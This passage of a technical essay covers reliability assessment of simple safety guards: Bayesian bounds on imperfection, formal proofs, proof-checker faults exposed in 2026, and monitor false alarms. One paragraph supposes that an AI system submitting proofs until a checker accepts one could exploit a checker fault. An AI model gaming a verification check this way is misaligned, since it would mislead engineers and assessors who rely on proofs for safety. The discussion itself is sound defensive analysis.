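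Some imperfect products survive their tests, so the assessor must also judge how often the process produces an imperfect product that never fails during its n demands. In one example, the assessor is certain that this happens less than 0.95% of the time and starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the products are perfect. The doubt falls to 2.1% after ten failure-free products and to 0.05% after 50.

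The result depends heavily on how much undetected imperfection the assessor can rule out with certainty. If the assessor can rule out only levels above 9.99%, ten failure-free products *raise* the doubt slightly, from 5% to 5.2%. The least favourable prior then includes a process in which just under 90% of products are perfect and nearly all the rest are reliable enough to pass every test. A failure-free record is evidence for such a process, because the process would almost certainly produce one.

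Zhao and colleagues imagine a company and a regulator negotiating over these inputs. If the regulator has about twice the company's doubt on each point, its final doubt is 0.12% instead of the company's 0.05%, which hardly matters. If the regulator also thinks that up to 9.8% of the products might be imperfect and still pass, its final doubt rises to 11%.

Observing more products usually helps more than running each one longer. In a simplified version of the model, where every imperfect product has a pfd of 10⁻³, increasing the number of products from 10 to 50 cuts the doubt from 2.1% to 0.05%. Increasing the demands per product from 10,000 to a million makes almost no difference, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed nearly every imperfect product. Longer runs matter if imperfect products fail only once in a million demands.

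Few companies have 50 similar products. The products also have to be alike in the relevant ways, and Zhao and colleagues find the similarity most convincing for a single product line built by the same team with the same methods and similar budgets and deadlines. Even then, a 0.05% doubt that the process succeeds 90% of the time supports only a pnp of about 10⁻¹. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, a pnp of 10⁻² with 95% confidence would take about 300 products, all known to be perfect.

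One product installed in many plants can provide a much larger sample if each plant is counted as a separate product would be. This gives the probability that the product is perfect in a randomly chosen plant. Zhao and colleagues warn that this probability cannot be used in the bound pA × pB, which needs the probability that the guard is perfect in the plant where the primary system's pfd was measured.

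### From perfection to survival

A fault too rare to appear in a long period of operation is also unlikely to cause a failure soon afterwards. Strigini and Povyakalo used this fact to derive a cautious bound on future survival.

Take an assessor who is 95% confident that the geofence is perfect and says nothing about how often an imperfect one would fail. The geofence has handled n arrivals without failing. What is the chance that it will handle another 10n? Let u be the chance that an imperfect geofence gets through the first n. If each arrival is an independent trial, its chance of getting through all 11n is u¹¹, and Bayes' theorem gives

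P(no failure in the next 10n) = (0.95 + 0.05u¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05u).

The assessor doesn't know u, so the cautious course is to try every value and keep the worst result.

| Failures expected in n arrivals, if imperfect | Chance that an imperfect geofence passes the first n | Chance that it then passes the next 10n | Assessor's probability of no failure in the next 10n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | almost 0 | 99.7% |
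| 1 | 37% | almost 0 | 98.1% |
| 0.24 | 78% | 9% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 97.1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 99.5% |

An imperfect geofence that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next 10n arrivals as well. The worst case is a rate in between, about one failure in every 4n arrivals, where the probability of survival is still 96.4%. Uncertainty about the failure rate cannot lower this probability, because a mixture of rates is never worse than the worst single rate.

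The bound depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, so 3,000 arrivals without failure support the same claim about the next 30,000 as a million do about the next ten million. By contrast, an observer with no prior knowledge, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would give the geofence only a 9% chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as its past operation.

Most of the 96.4% comes from the prior belief. A 95% confidence in perfection already guarantees a 95% chance of surviving for any length of time, so the failure-free run adds only 1.4 percentage points. The run helps more over the next n arrivals, where it raises the bound to 98.7% and so cuts the greatest possible risk of failure from 5% to 1.3%.

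### Bootstrapping

Developers often start a new system on a small scale and expand as it proves safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) works out how much expansion an accident-free record can justify. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of no accident, such as 95%. The bound then gives a *confidence horizon*, which is how much further the vehicles can operate before the guaranteed chance falls below that level. Each accident-free period extends the horizon and so supports the next period.

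The following table gives the horizon for a required 95% as a multiple of past operation. The last column gives it in calendar time for a fleet that grows at a constant rate.

| Prior confidence in perfection | Horizon in amount of operation | Horizon in time, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With 92% prior confidence and a fleet of constant size, two accident-free months support the remaining ten months of a one-year trial. A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner because it accumulates operation faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the operation so far takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. The horizon is then 1.45 times the period already completed. After five years, that is 7.2 years, or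 5.8 if the maker then opens a second identical factory.

An assessor who is 92% confident that the guard is perfect has at most an 8% risk of ever seeing it fail, however many periods follow, so repeated extensions do not each add another 5% risk.

A prior of 92% is plausible only for simple systems. Bishop and colleagues consider vehicles such as an autonomous crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-pit mine, protected by a simple safety monitor. They do not claim that such confidence is possible for cars sold to the public, which can meet dangerous traffic situations that are hard to detect and escape. For these cars, the assessor could claim only that the accident rate is below some very low limit, and the method would at first cover only short periods.

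A single accident also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming anyway, but a large enough fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents.

Even an assessor with strong prior beliefs may need a lot of failure-free operation to become confident that a system meets a conventional safety target. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is already 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a target of about one death per 100 million miles. To become 95% confident that the car meets the target, the assessor still needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million for someone who relies on the driving alone.

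### Koopman's objection

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, objected in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that such assumptions are normally wrong. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he also questions the standard definition of a safety case, which refers to "a given operating environment". Autonomous vehicles work in environments that change and nobody has fully defined, with unexpected obstacles and unfamiliar types of vehicle.

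Strigini accepted the point about the assumptions but defended the calculations. He replied that a claim is certainly too optimistic if it would not hold even when nothing changes.

This is a good defence of the argument that nobody can show a car to be safe by driving it, because a safety claim that fails even in the best case can be rejected. It is a weaker defence of bootstrapping, where the same assumption supports putting more vehicles on the road. A best-case calculation can justify that decision only if the best case is true.

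Bootstrapping is easier to defend when the claim is about perfection. A perfect geofence stays perfect however often each kind of arrival occurs, so the assessor's 95% guarantee still holds if that mix changes. A change could undermine only the extra 1.4 points from the failure-free run. Koopman's unexpected obstacles are a more serious problem, because a demand the developers never considered is outside the environment for which they claimed perfection.

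### Popov's criticism

Peter Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, thinks it is a mistake to describe a vehicle by a single accident probability. He calls this a black-box model because it treats a mile on an empty motorway and a mile through a crowded city as the same evidence. His own model gives each driving condition a separate accident probability, treats the mix of conditions as uncertain, and updates both the probabilities and the mix as the miles accumulate.

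Popov illustrates the difference with invented figures for five conditions. The assessor at first expects the worst condition to make up 10% of the driving and to cause 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. Five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, with 127 of those miles in the worst condition. The expected accident rate in that condition falls to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but its expected share of the driving rises to 23%. The expected overall rate rises from about 2.3 to about 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, so the assessor is less confident in the cars than before the accident-free driving.

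A black-box calculation and CBI both make the cars look safer from the same starting beliefs, even though CBI is meant to be conservative. The assessor starts with 82% confidence that the accident rate is below three per 1,000 miles. CBI raises this to 93%, while Popov's model lowers it to 76%. When Popov added two accidents to the 500 miles, CBI was instead much more pessimistic than his model. It gave about a one in a million chance that the rate was below one per 1,000 miles, whereas his model gave 2%.

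CBI guarantees the least favourable result only for a vehicle whose accident probability stays the same. The first comparison is consistent with that mathematics, but shows how much can depend on the condition. The worse result in Popov's example comes entirely from the change in where the cars are expected to drive. If the mix had stayed as the assessor first expected, the 500 miles would have lowered the overall rate to about 1.95 per 1,000 miles. An assessor should accept the new mix only if the test miles are a fair sample of future driving, which they are not if the testers chose difficult roads on purpose.

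Popov also assumes that an assessor who learns about one condition learns nothing about the others. He concedes that this may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. In his view, the black-box model has the opposite flaw, because it counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The actual dependence between conditions probably lies between these two extremes, but he leaves how assessors should estimate it for later work.

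Bishop and colleagues had already recognised the problem of changing conditions, and they pointed to two remedies under study. One was to monitor the changes and update the predictions, which Popov had helped to develop. The other was to accept extra pessimism in the result.

The criticism weakens a claim of perfection less, but it still affects the value of a failure-free run. Suppose the geofence's only possible faults involve strong wind, and 1% of its 10,000 successful arrivals were windy. Only those 100 arrivals tested for the faults. If the geofence moves to a region where half the arrivals are windy, the next 100,000 will include 50,000 windy ones. That is 500 times the number it has already handled, compared with ten times if the share of windy arrivals had stayed the same. The bound on survival falls from 96.4% to 95.1%, and almost all the benefit of the run disappears.

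*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes a practical use for the more detailed model. Each car would use data from the whole fleet to estimate how dangerous each condition is, and its own journeys to estimate how often it meets that condition. A maker could then warn or recall only the cars whose driving puts them outside the safety claim. Popov again had to invent his examples, because the American, British and German accident databases he examined were not detailed enough. His keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), also considered the effects of imperfect perception and imperfect safety monitors.

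### Dependent tests and updated software

Successive arrivals at the boundary are not really independent. If the drone arrives 100 times on one windy afternoon, the geofence faces much the same test 100 times. Bishop and colleagues expect the independent-trials model to be a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, and refer to Zhao and colleagues for a discussion.

Dependence between arrivals weakens some claims more than others. Suppose the geofence has handled 3,000 arrivals over 30 separate days, and its success depends almost entirely on the day's weather. The run is then closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, which is far too few to support a pfd of 10⁻³. But the survival bound uses only the ratio of future to past operation, so the assessor can count days instead of arrivals. Thirty failure-free days still give at least a 96.4% chance of another 300, as long as the days are independent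 and the weather follows the same pattern.

Software updates are harder to deal with because, strictly, a new version of the geofence has no record of its own. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if developers can show that a change has not made the system less safe, they may apply the old version's record to the new one, and any error will be on the side of caution. Strigini and others published worked examples of this reasoning in 2020 and 2021, including ways to allow for doubt about whether the change was an improvement.

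Even a small doubt about an update can outweigh the evidence from failure-free operation. If the assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the update has introduced a critical fault, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10n arrivals falls from 96.4% to 94.4%, which is below the 95% the assessor had before the geofence had run at all. Bishop and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems traditionally avoid changing critical functions for this reason. They add that with machine learning, repeated repairs might just make the failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

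The drone's developers can update the flying software and leave the geofence unchanged. The geofence's record still stands but may become less relevant. If the new software flies faster, the drone may reach the boundary at speeds that the geofence has never had to handle, which the record doesn't cover. If those speeds are above the limit that the developers assumed, even the original 95% no longer applies.

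## Proof and analysis as evidence that a guard is perfect

A failure-free run adds little to an assessor's confidence that the geofence is perfect. Most of that confidence has to come from examining the design and the code. Engineers can review both, analyse them with software tools and, if the program is small enough, prove that it has a stated property.

Aviation already relies on such evidence without putting a number on it. DO-178B, a set of guidelines for airborne software, sets more objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Rushby counts 57 objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, and associates these levels with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. He asks how eight more objectives could make software 100 times more reliable, and how one more could do the same again. That last objective only requires tests to cover the code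 more thoroughly, and coverage does not measure reliability. Rushby answers that the extra work makes the software more likely to be perfect, though nobody knows by how much.

*Formal verification* goes further than review or testing. Developers write the required property, the program and their assumptions in a mathematical language, and another program, called a *proof checker*, confirms that the property follows. Unlike a test, which covers one flight, the proof covers every flight that satisfies the assumptions.

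### A proof for a small geofence

Suppose the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The geofence reads the distance to the boundary ten times a second from a receiver accurate to within 3 metres. The geofence takes over as soon as a reading is 65 metres or less, and the handover takes at most half a second.

The proof that the drone stays inside starts from the first reading of 65 metres or less. The previous reading was above 65 metres, so the drone was then more than 62 metres from the boundary. It flies at most 2 metres between the two readings and at most another 10 during the handover, so it is still more than 50 metres away when it begins to brake. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the drone stops before it reaches the boundary.

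A proof checker would reject this argument, although many readers would accept it, because the first reading of the flight could be 65 metres or less, and no reading comes before it. The developers have to add the assumption that operators launch the drone far enough from the boundary, and someone then has to make sure that the operators do.

The argument so far shows only that the 65-metre rule meets the safety requirement, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *intent*. The developers still have to show that the code compares every reading with 65 (*correctness*) and that nothing else in the code does harm (*innocuity*). For each point, the table gives a fault that could remain even if the proof checker accepts the proof.

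| What has to be right | A fault that could survive |
|---|---|
| The safety property | The stored boundary leaves out a newly closed area |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | The limit of 20 metres per second is the drone's speed through the air, and a tailwind adds to it |
| The formal statement | The developers proved that the geofence sends a command, not that the drone stops |
| Code outside the proof | When the receiver has no new position, the routine that reads it returns the old one |
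| Code that no requirement called for | A logging routine fills the memory and halts the geofence |
| The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions | It translates a correct comparison wrongly |
| The hardware | A busy processor runs the check once a second instead of ten times |
| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof |

A tailwind of 5 metres per second makes one of the proof's assumptions false, so the proof does not cover this flight, although every step in it is still valid. The drone now approaches the boundary at 25 metres per second and needs 78 metres to stop. With the receiver error, the time between readings and the handover, the geofence would have to act about 96 metres from the boundary. It acts at 65 metres, so the drone may end up 31 metres outside.

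Proof tools can at least list a proof's assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation, for example, publishes the four assumptions behind its proofs about a system called SP1. One is that a channel between a simulated processor and its host computer is switched off. The proof checker doesn't test these assumptions, so people have to judge whether they are true.

Compilers also have faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, while testing AI methods for finding bugs, found a previously unknown fault in the compiler for Rust, a language many developers choose for its safety.

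### Rushby's estimate

Rushby turns these worries into a probability of non-perfection (pnp). He considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but leaves them out of his estimate. A simple guard takes its requirements directly from the safety case, so a mistake there would cast doubt on the whole system, not only the guard. The drone's assessor must still count this risk, either in the geofence's pnp or in the allowance for causes of failure that both channels share.

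The remaining risk that worries Rushby most is a mistake in writing the requirements and assumptions formally. Two assumptions may contradict each other, for instance if one developer states that the receiver's error never exceeds 3 metres and another that it reaches 5 metres near tall buildings. A proof checker will then accept a proof of anything, including that the drone never leaves. Developers can rule out a contradiction by showing one possible situation in which all the assumptions hold.

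A consistent specification can still be wrong. Researchers ran automated analysis on a number of specifications written in the formal language Z, some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. Rushby recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it and things that should not. If the geofence's developers proved that the drone stays inside at *any* speed, they would know their specification contained an error.

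Rushby's next concern is what the proof leaves out. Developers may prove an algorithm correct and then translate it into code by hand, or reason about exact square roots when the computer calculates approximate ones. He proposes generating tests from the most detailed specification and running them on the real equipment. He ranks faults in the proof checker last among his concerns.

For a guard with a target pnp of about 10⁻⁴, he thinks an assessor could reach 10⁻⁴ for mistakes in the formal statements, a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and 10⁻⁵ or less for the verification tools. These add up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the target. Littlewood and Rushby rely on this analysis when they call a pnp between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, although they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. Rushby leaves open whether anyone could justify 10⁻⁶.

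The range rests on judgement, because supporting even 10⁻² by counting would take about 300 perfect guards, and 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000. Rushby offers his own experience instead. Others have found flaws in some of his formal specifications, but none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. This is encouraging, but one expert's experience is too little evidence to distinguish 10⁻² from 10⁻⁴.

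### Where verified software has failed

A better test is to attack verified software and see where it breaks. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved parts of it correct in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An AI model did the work. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that nothing in the code showed it was verified, then let the model run 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

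In 105 million runs, the model found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte file could crash the program's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A second file of the same length, with a different stated size for its contents, could trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it, because "decompressing" the copy would give back the original. The developers proved other properties too, but an assessor who saw only this theorem could not tell whether the program compresses anything.

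The same author recalls a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues fuzzed CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. They found faults in the unverified front end, which handles the source code first, but none in the verified optimisation stages.

Cryptographic software has a similar record. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Kobeissi complains that developers do not make clear what the proofs leave uncovered. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by one of the people behind libcrux, also reports that over a decade of projects, bugs repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code while large verified components stayed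 free of them. Developers and users often found these bugs by manual review and testing.

These cases support confidence in code that a proof covers. They are weaker evidence that a guard has a low pnp, because a guard is perfect only if its whole channel is. Suppose the geofence's decision code has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a critical fault, and the unverified routine that reads the receiver has a 5% chance. The geofence's pnp is then about 5%, and a better proof of the decision code would hardly change it.

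Because a guard is much smaller than a cryptographic library or a compiler, its developers may be able to prove all of it correct, including the routine that reads the receiver.

### Faults in proof checkers

Proof checkers are often more complicated than the programs they check. Many therefore have a small *kernel* that applies the basic rules of logic, so that a mistake elsewhere in the tool cannot make a false theorem pass. Rushby cites HOL Light, whose kernel has about 400 lines and has been proved sound with a strengthened version of HOL Light. He wrote in 2009 that every major verification system had had flaws, but that he knew of no false result that had come into wider use.

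In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several such flaws in Lean. On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the fault required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Lean's developers received a report three days after Kumar's publication and issued a repair within an hour.

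Lean users can check a proof again with nanoda, a separately written kernel. But nanoda accepted the false disproof too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. Nanoda did not have the same fault as Lean, but Lean (2026) explains in its notes on the repair that Kumar's proof could exploit an unrelated fault in nanoda at the same time.

In August, Lean (2026) repaired two more kernel faults. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of them, but rejected two false proofs based on the other, which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. The same release dealt with problems beneath the kernel, including an old arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short proof that Lean accepted because of a fault outside the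 kernel, in a function that splits text.

Lean's record may look worse than other checkers' only because so many people are now attacking it. Machine Logic notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had faults of this kind.

A second checker helps, but an assessor cannot multiply the two checkers' failure probabilities because, as with any pair of fallible programs, their failures may not be independent. Someone looking for a false proof can also choose one that both checkers will accept.

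Whether faults in a proof checker matter for the geofence depends on who writes the proof. An engineer who honestly tries to prove the 65-metre rule is unlikely to run into a fault in how the checker handles nested data types, but an AI system that keeps submitting proofs until the checker accepts one might find such a fault without anyone intending it. Rushby's 10⁻⁵ for verification tools is therefore harder to defend for AI-written proofs, unless the developers restrict the constructions that the proof may use. They can also keep the proof and, with almost no effort, run it through each corrected version of several checkers.

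### The social process of proof

In the 1970s, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis made a more basic objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, discussed it, found alternative versions and used the result without running into contradictions, not because someone has checked every step.

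Checking alone had often failed to find errors in proofs. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and 11 years passed before anyone found the mistake. In another case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's.

DeMillo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never get this kind of attention. The theorems are long, messy and interesting only to the program's owner, so nobody else will discuss them. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line routine and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED", followed by 20,000 lines of proof, and they questioned why the programmer should believe it.

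Mathematicians have since come to trust proofs that nobody has read in full. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Georges Gonthier's proof of the same four-colour theorem, which he wrote in about 60,000 lines for a proof checker now called Rocq. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with the AI model Claude. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University already speaks of the hypothesis as solved, although WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports him saying that he does not understand the proof yet, but that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does.

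Rushby also replies that proofs about different programs share many underlying theories, such as those of clocks, and that these do get the wide use and scrutiny that DeMillo and colleagues wanted. He answers the philosopher James Fetzer too, who in the 1980s raised much the same hazards that Rushby lists. Rushby accepts that the hazards are real, but thinks developers should reduce them to a level that suits the system's risk instead of ignoring them or giving up on proof.

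These replies address whether a proof's steps are valid better than whether its specification and assumptions are right. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have studied its wording for more than 150 years, so the main question about a proof would be whether it is valid. The drone's specification has not had that scrutiny, and a proof checker can't establish whether the drone really brakes at 4 metres per second squared. People still need to read and debate the specification and its assumptions. A geofence's specification may fit on one page, which pilots and drone engineers can review without following the proof. DeMillo and colleagues' complaint about long and messy specifications therefore applies much more strongly to the flying software than to the geofence.

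### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, cost kept most developers from attempting proofs. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a 400-line geofence would take about one person-year to verify. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

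In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a fault, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One fault, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

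The proofs apply to compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They cover only single-threaded programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, running in a model of the Linux operating system.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new work look better than it should, because seL4's developers proved far more about their program than the absence of crashes. A geofence program that never crashes could still fail to intervene. The proof for a guard has to cover what the program does, so someone must first specify what it should do.

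Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make verification mainstream because a model can write proofs and a checker can test them. He argues that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. He thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the events of 2026 have made that claim less convincing. He also expects the difficulty to shift to specifications, where people have to decide whether the property proved is the one they care about.

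Anthropic's bug-finding tests give a rough measure of that difficulty. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Help Net Security reports that when they supplied the rule, the model found all 21 by attempting informal proofs of correctness and 20 by reviewing the code. When the model had to work out the rule from the code, it found eight by attempting proofs and 11 by reviewing the code.

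Newer models are better at inferring the rule. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by review alone, although it may have remembered some of the older ones from training. But mistakes in the requirements are hard to find by reading code. A model that reads the geofence's code will find a limit of 20 metres per second, but it can't tell from the code that this figure ignores the wind.

Software can generate a program's specification when there is something to compare the program with. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that a tool produced specifications for 1,276 translations of existing code without human judgement, in a project that Theorem estimates would have taken 2.5 person-years to verify by hand. A translation is correct if it does the same as the original, but a new geofence has no original to compare it with.

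Faster proof can still improve specifications indirectly, by letting developers try more of Rushby's challenges. When each proof takes months, developers will attempt few beyond the one they need. If an AI model can attempt hundreds overnight, they can check whether the drone stays inside with a weaker battery, a late reading or a tailwind of 5 metres per second. The tailwind proof would fail and expose the mistake about speed. But a person or model has to propose the tailwind case first, and if one model writes the specification, the code and the challenges, it may omit the wind from all of them.

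Proofs that take less work could also begin to supply the track record that pnp estimates lack. Suppose years of use and attack revealed no violation of the proved property in any of the 123 libraries. If those libraries were a fair sample of what the method produces, an assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.4% of libraries verified this way violate the property. That would be close to the weaker end of the range that Littlewood and Rushby call credible, though only for a claim that the software does not crash.

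## Monitors that run continuously and the cost of false alarms

A reactor's protection system is needed only in emergencies, and if it acts unnecessarily, it leaves the reactor in a safe state. A drone's flight software, however, runs continuously, and stopping it in mid-air is dangerous. Engineers can still guard such a system with a *monitor*, a simple program that continuously checks a safety property and raises an alarm when it no longer holds. Something else must then respond to the alarm.

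Suppose a monitor measures how far the drone tilts. If the tilt passes 60 degrees, the monitor treats the drone as out of control, stops the motors and opens a parachute. The monitor can fail in two ways. In a *missed intervention*, the flight software loses control and the monitor does nothing. In a *false alarm*, the monitor opens the parachute although the drone is flying properly. Littlewood and Rushby's 2012 paper gives a separate bound for each.

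### From probabilities to rates

The flight software is constantly in control and has no separate demands, so its reliability is measured in failures per hour rather than as a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

False alarms need to be expressed as a rate for a different reason. The monitor should stay silent whenever nothing is wrong, and those periods are stretches of time rather than countable events. A monitor that checks the tilt ten times a second has 36,000 chances an hour to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent one in a million chance of raising one, the parachute would open needlessly about once every 28 hours on average.

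For a guard that acts on demands, such as the geofence, Littlewood and Rushby assume that demands arrive at random at a constant average rate, and they multiply that rate by the bound on the pfd. If the drone reaches its boundary twice an hour and the pair's pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, the drone escapes at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Rarer demands lower this rate, but they do not reduce false alarms in the same way. A protection system that the reactor needs once a year can miss only one demand a year, but it could shut the reactor down needlessly during any of the year's more than 8,700 hours.

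Either of a reactor's two protection systems can trigger an unnecessary shutdown, so adding the second one adds false alarms. In the monitored drone, the flying software may fly badly, but only the monitor can open the parachute, so any false alarm must come from the monitor.

### The two bounds

The argument for the geofence applies again, with the flying software's failure rate in place of its pfd. The monitor can miss an intervention only if the software loses control and the monitor is imperfect, so assessors can multiply the failure rate by the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for equipment that both channels share:

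rate of missed interventions ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

A false alarm doesn't require the flying software to fail. It requires only a monitor with a fault that can cause false alarms, and an occasion on which that fault takes effect:

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB × PB2.

The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for the drone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| FA | Rate at which the flying software loses control, leaving out failures counted in M1 | 10⁻³ per hour |
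| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss an intervention | 10⁻³ |
| M1 | Rate of missed interventions caused by shared equipment, such as a tilt sensor | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| FB | Rate of false alarms from the monitor, if it has a fault that can cause them | 10⁻³ per hour |
| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has such a fault | 10⁻² |
| M2 | Rate of false alarms caused by shared equipment | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
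| c1 | Cost of a missed intervention | $1 million |
| c2 | Cost of a false alarm | $10,000 |

The monitor needs separate probabilities of imperfection for false alarms and for failures to act, because it can be perfect in one respect and useless in the other. For example, a monitor that never opens the parachute never raises a false alarm, but it provides no protection.

M1 has the same role in the calculation as the common-cause term C, but it covers less. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the monitor's property comes straight from the safety case, while the operational channel follows its own detailed requirements, so an assessor's doubts about the two should be unrelated. The only remaining link is shared equipment, whose failure rate designers can reduce. This argument is persuasive when the two sets of requirements have different origins. If the safety case and the operational channel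 both rely on the same wrong figure for the drone's weight, the doubts are linked again, and M1 as defined does not account for that link.

Littlewood and Rushby also multiply FB by PB2, assuming that an assessor's beliefs about the two are independent. They ask why an imperfect monitor's failure rate should depend on the probability of imperfection. One possible reason is that a careless team may produce more faults and worse ones.

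### What a false alarm costs

Multiplying each rate by the cost of the failure gives the total risk per hour:

risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB × PB2).

For the drone, missed interventions occur at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and cost $1.10 per flight hour. False alarms occur at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, ten times as often, but cost only 11 cents per flight hour. Without the monitor, failures of the flying software would cost $1,000 per flight hour.

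The balance changes if the drone flies over crowds, where an unexpected parachute descent might also cost $1 million. In the next table, M2 stays at 10⁻⁶ and the evidence about the monitor varies.

| FB, per hour | PB2 | False alarms per hour, at most | Hourly cost at $10,000 each | Hourly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | $100 | $10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | $0.11 | $11 |
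| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | $0.02 | $2 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | $0.02 | $2 |

In the first row, an imperfect monitor might open the parachute every hour. Over crowds, the bound on the cost of false alarms is then ten times the cost of flying with no monitor, even though the monitor has a 99% chance of being perfect.

When false alarms are grave, the monitor must meet a strict requirement because it can cause one without any other failure. PB1 is multiplied by the failure rate of the flying software, which is already low, so a modest value such as 10⁻³ greatly reduces missed interventions. PB2 is not multiplied by that rate. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it may have to be about 10⁻⁶ unless false alarms do little harm or testing has shown FB to be small. With an FB of 10⁻³, they think a PB2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

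Testing for false alarms is fairly easy because developers can run the monitor on ordinary flights with the parachute disconnected, and every hour provides evidence. About 3,000 hours without a false alarm would support an FB of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. Missed interventions are harder to test for this way because developers would have to wait for the flying software to lose control.

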